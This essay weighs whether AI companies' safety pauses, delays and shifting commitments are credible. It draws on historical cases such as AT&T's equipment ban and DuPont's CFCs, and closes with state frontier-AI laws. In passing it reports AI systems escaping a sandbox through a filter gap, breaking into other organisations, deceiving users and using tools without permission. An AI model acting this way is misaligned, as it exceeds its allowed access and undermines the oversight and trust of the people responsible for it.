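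Listeners can also discount an interested source too heavily. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American doctors to read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary listed the funder as a drug company, listed it as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, or listed no funder. The doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one. But the odds were also about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had, and this discount was about as large for rigorous trials as for poor ones.

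It is reasonable to discount a claim somewhat when the speaker has an interest in it. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review of earlier studies, found that research sponsored by drug and device companies reported favourable results about 27 per cent more often than other research. But a rigorous design gives the sponsor less room to influence the result, so the discount should be smaller for more rigorous research. So a careful test of Claude that Anthropic describes in enough detail for others to repeat deserves more weight than Amodei's forecast for the next year, even though both come from the same company.

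### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first slowed down in the summer, when it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no sum. OpenAI had also begun to monitor its models much more closely in training and testing, and it estimated that this took extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models used to run. Unlike the expense of a pause, this expense continues for as long as the monitoring does.

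Gina Neff, who runs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's announcement of a pause "the case for safety by press release", as tbreak reported. Her doubt is reasonable, because OpenAI's own account was the main evidence for what it had done. Still, the announcement was more than advertising, because a company that pauses in public gives its rivals an opening to say that they had no need to. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

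The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed another escape. OpenAI had set an agent to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the agent found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools, until it had closed the gap and retested the system.

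A purely commercial company might well have done most of this. Two months earlier OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and a court would be unlikely to forgive a second attack through a hole OpenAI already knew about. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Florida's attorney general asked a court during the pause to halt the development of ChatGPT. However, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, although the reward system had correctly penalised the escape. OpenAI could have repaired the filter and kept training the model, so abandoning the model is better evidence of real concern than the pause.

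OpenAI said at the end of November that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had accepted this without knowing whether other companies kept to comparable standards. This is plausible, but OpenAI could easily have said the same if it were untrue, and it had a reason to, since the post also asked for common standards that would spare careful companies this disadvantage. OpenAI has not published a figure for lost revenue or computing time that would let outsiders judge how much it gave up.

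In the same weeks, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its leading model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and for telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes used outside tools without permission.

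OpenAI lost less by skipping this version than the headlines implied. The predecessor had been out for less than a month, and much of the work was not wasted because OpenAI hoped to train later versions from the same base model. Altman described the decision as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. He was probably right, since a program that misreports its own work is a bad product, and even a software company unconcerned about human extinction would hesitate to sell one. But OpenAI could have skipped the version quietly, and its public admission gave outsiders useful information about the fault.

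### When caution sells

In the post that Townhall reproduced, David Sacks says caution is "just giving customers what they want", a point that applies directly to GPT-6.1 Astra. If he is right, strategic companies will pause and withdraw models more often, and doing so will be weaker evidence of sincerity. In the worked example, suppose strategic speakers take the costly act 60 per cent of the time instead of 20. Seeing it then raises the listener's belief to only 48 per cent instead of 61, little more than the 43 per cent reached through words alone.

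A company acting in its commercial interest still has more reason to pause when its models are misbehaving than when they are not. Suppose such companies pause 60 per cent of the time if there is danger and 20 per cent if there is none. A pause would then raise the listener's belief in the danger to 68 per cent, while the chance that the company was sincere would hardly move from 50 per cent. Similarly, passengers learn something about an airline's aircraft when it grounds them, even if it does so to avoid lawsuits.

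Sacks's argument therefore weakens the companies' claim to good character more than it weakens the evidence that something is wrong with their models. The commercial motive also explains caution about everyday faults much better than caution about extinction. Customers punish a company whose model lies about its work or breaks into somebody's computer, but they have no similar way to punish a company for taking a small risk of a worldwide catastrophe. So a pause prompted by everyday faults is weak evidence of the larger danger.

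### Anthropic's delays

One of Anthropic's reported delays lasted almost a week. In February 2025 its safety staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons, and Amodei let them test it before the launch. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg, notes that he was then closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and that he found the decision "painful". The tests showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared. A week's delay is minor compared with being blamed for a biological attack, so any prudent company might have accepted it.

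Anthropic gave up more by holding back Claude Mythos. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that keeping the model back from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a critic's personal blog. Outsiders could see that Anthropic was restricting the model to selected organisations, but they couldn't tell how much of the delay was voluntary. Releasing a powerful hacking tool to everyone would also have carried commercial risks.

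On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks mattered in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, six weeks would use up half of Anthropic's lead. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security work.

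On its face, Anthropic's delay is a stronger signal than OpenAI's pauses. A company that stops after an accident may only be limiting the damage, whereas Anthropic says it stopped before one. It also didn't wait for its rivals, although its earlier offer to slow down had depended on them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi had concluded from the company's October filing that it would not slow frontier development on its own, and that the filing played down its willingness to pay for safety. The six-week delay is some evidence against the first conclusion, though it is short.

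The main weakness is that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. As Tech Trenches points out, outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when training starts. A post quoted by the conservative site Hot Air accuses Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the failure as "heroic moral restraint". Any company that is running late could easily say it was being careful.

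Anthropic's share prospectus makes it less likely that the company simply invented the pause. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* shows that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and had warned that such pauses could cost it revenue and let rivals get ahead. Investors can sue over lies in a prospectus, so lying there is much riskier than lying in an essay. For this reason, even Tech Trenches, which is hostile, accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. Anthropic's own engineers also know what they were working on in November, and any of them could contradict Amodei.

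The prospectus also gives a more commercial reason for the delay, saying that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of its model weights and intellectual property. The November essay, by contrast, gives equal prominence to alignment. Stolen weights could be dangerous, but they are also the company's most valuable asset, so a business that cared only about money would guard them too. The delay is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic takes theft seriously and weaker evidence that it fears losing control of its models.

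Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, so investors did not visibly treat it as a loss. The blog admits that this proves little, because the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy them. Investors might also have already absorbed the news from the prospectus.

Anthropic also went on selling new models. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" and said the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Yet it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its listing. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi had suggested that Anthropic was in a position to respond by holding back its own strongest models until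 the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic had not promised to do this, and a tacit understanding with a rival might have caused it legal trouble. But a company with a clear lead could have sent a much more convincing signal by giving up a release that customers were waiting for than by postponing a training run they could not see.

Another restriction in the November essay is close to cheap talk. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety, and Tech Trenches found no sign that anyone outside the company checks whether it waits the full 14 days. The rule could become informative if an embedded evaluator examined records of the model's activity.

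### Commitments that change

A company gives something up by making a promise only if it would suffer for breaking it. KTVU quotes Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the promise doesn't specify what test result or event would lead the company to that belief. A company that never intended to stop could have made the same promise. The safety policies of both companies look more demanding because they tie particular safeguards to particular levels of capability, but the companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them.

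Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they might be. The company promised to define the fourth level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not define the fourth level as promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the new policy did contain capability thresholds for the fourth level, but Obsolete found that it lacked the detailed warning signs originally promised.

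The lapse did not by itself make Claude Opus 4 dangerous, and Anthropic published the change in a marked-up document on its website. Still, Anthropic removed the requirement before having to meet it. Nathan Calvin's later complaint, that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally, is more serious because the company might have lost its lead by keeping that promise.

OpenAI loosened its own policy in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards quietly. But OpenAI decides whether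 they are met, and the clause lets the least careful serious competitor influence how careful OpenAI has to be. A sincere company might want such a clause because it saw no point in losing to a reckless rival, but a cynical company would also want it, so that it could relax its safeguards to compete.

Some revisions make a policy stricter. When OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, Axios reported that most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has since stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training and has required a safety review before each new stage of use. A company that never changed a policy written before the Hugging Face attack would deserve criticism too, so a change is suspect mainly when it removes a requirement just as meeting it would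 have become expensive.

A change of that kind should make the listener trust the company's next warning less. Suppose strategic companies drop expensive promises 60 per cent of the time and sincere ones 30 per cent, since sincere companies face competitive pressure too. A listener who first thought the company equally likely to be strategic or sincere should now put the chance that it is sincere at one in three. Its next warning will then raise the listener's belief in the danger from 30 to 37 per cent, instead of the 43 per cent it would have reached before the promise was dropped.

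## What dominant firms said about safety in the past

Critics of AI developers often compare them with earlier companies that used safety as an argument against competitors. Those old disputes are easier to judge than the current one about AI, because courts and historians have read the companies' internal papers and know which dangers turned out to be real. The main questions about each company are what danger it claimed, whether the danger existed, who would gain from the proposed remedy, and how the dispute ended. The fullest records concern AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system until the 1980s.

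### AT&T's case for a single system

AT&T lost its protection from competitors when Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents expired in the 1890s. By 1907 the company and its affiliates, known together as the Bell System, held only 49.2 per cent of the American market, according to 山口 (Yamaguchi) in *ヴェイル時代のベル・システム*. The Bell System and its rivals refused to connect their networks, so a shop that wanted to receive calls from every customer in town had to pay for two telephones.

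Theodore Vail, who returned as AT&T's president that year, argued that one company should run the whole telephone system. Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, reconstructs his reasoning from the company's annual reports. Vail reasoned that a telephone is worth more when it reaches more people, and that nobody can predict whom they will urgently need to call, so dividing customers between networks makes the service worse for everyone. He did not believe that separate companies could keep their equipment compatible. He also did not want the law to make them connect, because small companies would then profit from AT&T's larger network without having built it. He accepted public regulation in return for a monopoly. According to a newspaper report, *For Public Control*, nobody in financial circles had expected him to endorse regulation so frankly.

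Merchants in New York and Chicago opposed second telephone companies because split networks were a nuisance. But competition had also brought in many subscribers. In Indianapolis in 1898, a business paid $72 a year to reach 2,286 other telephones. After a rival company arrived, a business that subscribed to both networks paid $94 and could reach 21,000. Mueller concludes that Vail's doctrine was a coherent set of principles rather than a ploy for momentary advantage, though it served AT&T very well. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (2d Cir. 1983), AT&T had an absolute and lawful monopoly until 1956 on long-distance calls, and on local service in areas with more than four-fifths of the country's telephones.

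### Devices that might harm the network

AT&T forbade customers to attach any equipment that it had not supplied, and it cut off those who disobeyed. Its subsidiary Western Electric made the telephones, so the rule protected a second monopoly. AT&T said the rule was needed for safety, because a faulty device might send a dangerous voltage down the line and shock a repair worker. It also warned that such a device could transmit so strong a signal that neighbours heard each other's calls, or cause wrong numbers and incorrect bills.

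The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped on to a telephone to keep people nearby from overhearing the speaker. Its maker sold more than 125,000 of them over the years. In 1948 the company complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, that AT&T was telling shops and customers not to use the device. According to the website History of Computer Communications, AT&T replied that the cup distorted speech, so anyone in the country might get "a lousy telephone call" from a user.

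The FCC took seven years to decide and then sided with AT&T, although it had found that the Hush-a-Phone cup did no physical harm to the network. The D.C. Circuit overturned that decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle v. United States of America* (1956). The judges reasoned that a caller could muffle his voice just as well with a cupped hand, and that neither method affected anyone but the two people on the line. They said customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". They also thought the procedure looked unfair, because AT&T could sell equipment until the regulator stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for permission.

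The FCC then told AT&T to allow any device that did no harm, but AT&T wrote its new rules so narrowly that they still excluded most equipment. In 1959 a Texan inventor, Thomas Carter, began selling the Carterfone, a cradle that let someone on an ordinary telephone talk to someone on a two-way radio. Although it had no electrical connection to the line, AT&T prohibited it. Carter sued, and the court sent the question to the FCC. AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the system because it was responsible for making the system work. It also predicted that independent manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their equipment obsolete.

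The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down AT&T's rule because it banned harmless devices along with harmful ones. The commissioners reasoned that AT&T had barred the Carterfone without regard to its effects, so it made no difference whether the company had known the device was harmless. They invited AT&T to set technical standards instead.

AT&T instead chose to make customers with other companies' equipment rent a protective device, which it would install between the equipment and the line. In *Did regulation keep pace with technology?*, the economic historian Temin considers this AT&T's first step towards competition and notes that its chairman, H.I. Romnes, publicly welcomed competitors. Temin describes the committee that recommended the device as engineers who were wary of outsiders and turned their fear of the unknown into detailed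 disaster scenarios. The engineers could have taken reassurance from the small telephone companies, military bases and television networks that had been connecting their own equipment for years without evident trouble.

The protective device cost about $6 a month, while renting a home telephone from AT&T cost about $1.25. Litton, a manufacturer that later sued AT&T, gave the example of two Atlanta hotels with the same brand of switchboard. Only the hotel that had bought its switchboard, rather than leasing it from AT&T, needed the device. In its December 1968 order, *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions*, the FCC let the device requirement take effect without approving it.

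The FCC commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to study how serious the danger was. In 1970 the Academy agreed with AT&T that uncontrolled connections could harm the network, but found that either AT&T's devices or a properly enforced system of technical standards could prevent the harm. According to AT&T's account, as recorded by the Second Circuit, the Academy preferred the devices on balance because it thought a public agency, not a private company, should run a system of standards.

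AT&T still had no good evidence that competitors' equipment had done any harm. In 1973 state regulators, many of whom sympathised with the company, studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and concluded that the equipment had made service worse. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies', according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. AT&T's studies found over 25 per cent more reports of trouble on ordinary lines with customers' equipment. But many of those lines would also have carried AT&T's protective devices, which Litton said sometimes broke down. AT&T officials later conceded that the studies proved nothing.

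Litton's lawyers obtained internal papers that were more damaging. Early in 1968 an AT&T task force rejected a protective device as "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier" and recommended technical standards. In a report from about 1971, AT&T admitted to a "credibility gap", because the telephone companies found it virtually impossible to cite cases of harm. Another AT&T report, in 1972, recommended dropping the requirement. In 1973 AT&T's new chairman, John deButts, told state regulators that the network was too valuable to put at risk, and AT&T formally opposed technical standards.

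A jury found that AT&T had done so in bad faith and awarded Litton about $92 million, which the law tripled. The Second Circuit upheld the verdict in 1983. AT&T objected that state regulators had taken its side and that Litton had failed for other reasons, including a bribery scandal. The judges had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton, so their account is not neutral, but the most damaging evidence came from AT&T's own files.

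By then the FCC had settled the technical question. In 1975 it adopted a registration programme that let any manufacturer connect equipment directly if it met a technical standard. The Fourth Circuit, another appeals court, upheld the rules in 1977, and a year later the FCC stopped requiring extra protective circuits in registered business switchboards. The standard guards against the same faults that AT&T had described, such as hazardous voltages and excessive signal power. One answering machine, the Phonemate, turned out to be capable of harming the network after the FCC had assumed that its four batteries could not. AT&T was right that bad equipment could do harm, but wrong that it had to control the equipment itself to prevent it.

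Regulators who had learned to distrust AT&T could also reject its valid objections. When MCI and other small companies applied to carry private business traffic by microwave radio, AT&T objected that they would take the cheapest routes and leave it to support the rest of the network. The FCC predicted that only 3 per cent of AT&T's revenue would be at risk, but MCI went on to compete for ordinary calls as well. Temin writes that AT&T's arguments were correct, but people assumed otherwise because the arguments were self-serving.

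### Edison, the meatpackers and DuPont

Thomas Edison's campaign against alternating current was cruder than anything AT&T did, but he seems to have believed the current was dangerous. His company lit cities with low-voltage direct current, which needed thick copper cables and could not travel far. George Westinghouse's alternating current could travel much further because it was sent at high voltage, which transformers reduced near the customer. In February 1888 Edison's company issued a pamphlet on the dangers of alternating current. That summer Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, electrocuted dogs in public demonstrations with help from Edison's laboratory. Brown also wanted a legal limit of 300 volts on alternating current, which would have removed its main advantage.

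High-voltage wires did kill people. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of overhead wires in Manhattan, in front of a crowd. Edison had privately predicted in 1886 that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. His private and public statements were much the same, whereas AT&T's staff privately doubted what their chairman said in public.

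Edison's proposed remedy, a complete ban on alternating current, was still a bad one, because better insulation, buried cables and electrical codes made alternating current safe enough for ordinary use. Legislators did not ban it, and in 1892 his company merged with a competitor to form General Electric, which itself sold alternating current. The economic historian Paul David has argued that Edison's campaign was a rational attempt to slow the rival system while he prepared to leave the business.

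Small businesses were the first to complain about safety in the meat trade. By the 1880s a few large Chicago packers were sending chilled beef across the country by rail, and local butchers who could not match their prices claimed the beef came from diseased cattle. Several European governments had also banned American pork because they feared trichinosis, a disease caused by a parasitic worm. A government certificate would reassure customers at home and abroad, and the federal inspection law of 1891 provided one at taxpayers' expense. The economist Gary Libecap argues in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust* (1992) that commercial rivalry lay behind much of the alarm about beef.

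The danger was plainer in 1906, when Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filth in the Chicago packing houses and investigators sent by President Theodore Roosevelt confirmed much of it. The large packers said they favoured wider inspection, but they wanted the Treasury to pay for it and did not want to print dates on their cans. They won on both points. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the large packers welcomed regulation because it would burden their smaller competitors, much as Stigler's theory predicts. However, until Congress changed the law in 1967, it exempted slaughterhouses that sold only within their own state. This spared many small businesses the burden but left their customers with whatever inspection the state provided.

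DuPont was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the evidence for years, while promising in newspaper advertisements to stop production if credible research showed a threat to health. In 1986 it changed its position and supported international limits. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol the next year, and in March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

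DuPont had good commercial reasons to want a law restricting CFCs. Substitutes were more expensive, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained on sale, and DuPont was better equipped to develop them than most of its competitors. *There's Money in the Air* (1997), by James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, largely attributes the company's change of policy to these incentives. But DuPont had abandoned most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, so it had no finished product ready. The chemists were right about the damage CFCs did, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering, so a government that had rejected the treaty because it suited DuPont would have made a serious mistake.

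### Companies that denied harm

Tobacco and oil companies are the usual examples of corporate dishonesty about danger, but they were dishonest by playing it down. In January 1954 American cigarette makers told readers of more than 400 newspapers that they believed their products were not injurious to health, although researchers had already linked smoking to lung cancer. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

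Exxon's scientists began predicting global warming in the late 1970s. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared their forecasts with later temperatures in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023) and found that between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate. In public, the company stressed how uncertain the science was.

AI developers warn of harm rather than deny it, as Nicolas Kayser-Bril observed. But even a company that has denied harm for decades may later find regulation useful. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported the 2009 law that let the US Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because restrictions on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to catch up with the leader, though that advantage did not make smoking any less deadly.

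| Company | What it said about danger | Was the danger real? | Who would gain from the remedy? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Outside devices would harm the network | In principle, but AT&T never proved a case | AT&T | A public standard, open to all manufacturers |
| Edison's company | Alternating current would kill people | Yes, but engineers could reduce it | Edison's company | Alternating current won, under safety codes |
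| Large meatpackers | Federal inspection would prove their meat safe | Yes in pork and dirty plants, doubtful in much of the beef | The packers and consumers | Inspection at public expense |
| DuPont | CFCs were safe, then that they needed limits | Yes | DuPont and the public | A worldwide phase-out |
| Tobacco companies | Smoking was not proven harmful | Yes | The public, and later Philip Morris | Court judgments and regulation |
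| Exxon | Climate science was too uncertain | Yes | The public and producers of cleaner energy | Still in dispute |

Nobody can tell from this list how often a dominant company's warnings are false, because historians and lawyers study scandals and have less reason to write about a large company whose sound warning led to a sensible rule.

### How far the comparison fits AI

AT&T warned mainly about other companies' products, while AI developers also warn about their own. AI developers can also point to actual harm, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic admitted that Claude had hacked three organisations. AT&T spent years looking for a single harmful incident among its competitors. There is therefore less reason to suspect AI developers of using danger as a pretext than there was to suspect AT&T.

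The comparison with AT&T fits much better when Amodei warns about open-weight models, which compete with Claude. Like AT&T, he relies mostly on what might happen, because the break-ins involved closed models. He has more reason to do so, since AT&T could learn from decades of harmless connections, while each new AI model can do things the last one could not. A telephone company can also disconnect a faulty device, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

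The FCC's eventual solution was to test equipment regardless of who made it. Amodei asks for something similar, since his tests would apply to both open and closed models. Anthropic's restriction on using Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI research is more like AT&T's protective device. Anthropic alone decided who needed the restriction and exempted its own staff, much as AT&T exempted the switchboards it leased out.

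A technical standard worked for telephones because engineers could measure voltage and signal power and agree on safe limits. Nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether an AI model could escape human control or help someone start a pandemic. The vaguer a test is, the more power it gives to whoever runs it, so it matters more that the examiner does not compete with the company being tested.

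AT&T also gained from the dispute, although it eventually lost. The FCC rejected its ban in 1968 but did not adopt the first registration rules until 1975, and Litton had left the market the year before. Compensation in 1983 did not give customers the competition they had missed. A bad AI rule could do similar damage even if a court later struck it down. But delaying regulation can also do harm. DuPont and its competitors sold CFCs for more than a decade while scientists argued about the evidence.

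### The early internet and the Ottoman press

Andy Konwinski, a critic of concentrated power in AI, prefers to compare AI with the early internet. He says the telephone and computer companies of that time were the counterparts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and had every incentive to build a closed system. In his view, people prevented this by making particular decisions at critical moments. Vint Cerf helped develop the protocols that let different networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it.

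The internet became open partly because a government agency overruled AT&T, a dominant company, so Konwinski's example is also an argument for some kinds of regulation. Open protocols would have been much less useful to the public if AT&T had kept the right to decide who could attach a modem, the device that connects a computer to a telephone line. According to History of Computer Communications, more than 10,000 of AT&T's protective devices for modems were in use by January 1972. The registration rules later let people plug in an approved modem without one.

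The early internet also supports his proposal for a research commons, since American government agencies paid for much of it. But anyone can copy a protocol for almost nothing, while training a frontier model costs billions of dollars. The internet's openness also made it less secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread out of control and disabled thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected. Their owners could clean the machines and carry on, but it would be much harder to recover from a biological weapon made with AI's help.

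Yann LeCun's favourite comparison is with the Ottoman Empire. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024 that the empire had banned printing in Arabic for 200 years. He had once assumed its rulers wanted to protect religious dogma, but a minister from the United Arab Emirates had told him they were protecting the calligraphers. If that were true, it would be a striking example of incumbents using the state to suppress a technology.

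Historians are not sure that Ottoman sultans banned printing. In the usual story, Bayezid II prohibited it in 1485 and Selim I renewed the prohibition in 1515. Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), traced the story to European writers, beginning with the French traveller André Thevet in 1584, and found no good evidence for either decree. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by about 1500, and a decree of 1588 protected merchants who imported printed books in Arabic.

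Some scholars do accept that the state restricted printing. Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argue in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012) that the sultans feared it would weaken the religious authorities who gave them legitimacy. İbrahim Müteferrika had the sultan's permission when he opened his Turkish-language press in the 1720s. But printing may have spread slowly because readers preferred manuscripts and Arabic script was hard to typeset. The story of a ban to protect calligraphers' jobs is too doubtful to support an argument about AI. The comparison also holds only if AI is no more dangerous than books, which is the point in dispute.

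### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Vail argued something similar about the telephone network, and critics now ask whether the same is true of AI. If it is, a few companies will probably dominate frontier AI whatever the safety rules are. Otherwise, rules that keep competitors out could do much more harm, because they would block more competition.

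The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think AI may well be a natural monopoly. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) summarises their argument before disputing it. Training a leading model is very expensive, but answering one more question costs very little, so a company's average cost falls as it gains customers. Customers also supply data that the company can use to improve its model, which attracts more customers. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore want the government to consider acting early, for example by regulating prices or paying for a public alternative.

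Goldstein and Salib, who both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, reply that the cost of training is small compared with the market. They suggest that a model might cost $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, when OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. One company could then serve every customer for $6 billion, while two companies that each trained a model and served half the customers would spend $7 billion between them. Because one company is cheaper, the example meets the textbook definition of a natural monopoly, provided that the running cost per customer stays the same. But the second model adds only a sixth to the total, and competition could easily save customers more than that. Goldstein and Salib have a good argument that the waste is tolerable, but this is a more modest claim than the one in their title.

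They also argue that imitation is cheap. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a better model for just over $5 million, though that figure excludes the research that made the model possible. Customers' data matters less than it used to, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in virtual environments that their engineers build. Google looked like the obvious monopolist in 2017, but two newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, then overtook it.

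These points apply more to models that are a few months old than to the newest ones. Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly although cheaper models are available, so many customers evidently think a small lead is worth paying for. Anthropic has also committed so much money to computing that few newcomers could raise enough to compete at the frontier, even if most of that money goes to serving customers.

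Recursive self-improvement could favour the leader more than customers' data did. If the best model speeds up work on its successor, its developer may pull further ahead each year, even with no more customers than its rivals. Imitators could keep up more easily if they were allowed to use the leading model for their own research or train on its outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic's limits on research with Claude and its campaign against distillation would therefore help the leader stay ahead.

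Even if the market becomes concentrated, Goldstein and Salib would leave it alone for now, because the hope of temporary monopoly profits encourages companies to innovate, as patents do. That argument justifies tolerating profits earned by making a better model, but not control over everything that other people build with one. The telephone network may have been a natural monopoly, but the market for telephones was not. Once the FCC separated the two, customers no longer needed AT&T's approval for every device they wanted to connect.

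## Whether the proposed rules would protect large developers

Regulators ended AT&T's control over telephone equipment with a standard that any manufacturer could meet. Whether AI rules would be as open depends on details that Anthropic's critics seldom discuss, such as who must comply, what compliance involves and who can stop a model. Three American states have passed safety laws for frontier AI, and Anthropic has twice proposed a federal law. The state laws may be the only ones for some time, because Trump can veto a federal bill. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the bill's supporters would struggle to find the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a veto.

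### The state laws

California's SB 53 (reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to anyone who uses more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations to train a model. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of companies under the same control, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must publish basic facts about it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

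California's SB 53 gives no official the power to block a model. Each developer writes its own framework and decides how much risk to accept, and the state can penalise developers that break their own rules. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law and kept a separate safety policy, and he worries that companies could treat such requirements as paperwork.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI might not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The attack might have qualified under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill dated the day after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, would count any loss of control of a frontier model.

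The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite removed the ban. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the laws of California, New York and Illinois very similar, except that Illinois requires audits. New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois copied those figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

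Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, uses California's thresholds. From 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars any financial interest between developer and auditor and forbids the developer from tying the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and followed its own framework, a much easier test to pass than whether its models are safe. Large developers must also register with the state and share the cost of running the scheme. If Illinois divides that cost equally, a company that has just crossed the threshold will pay as much as Google.

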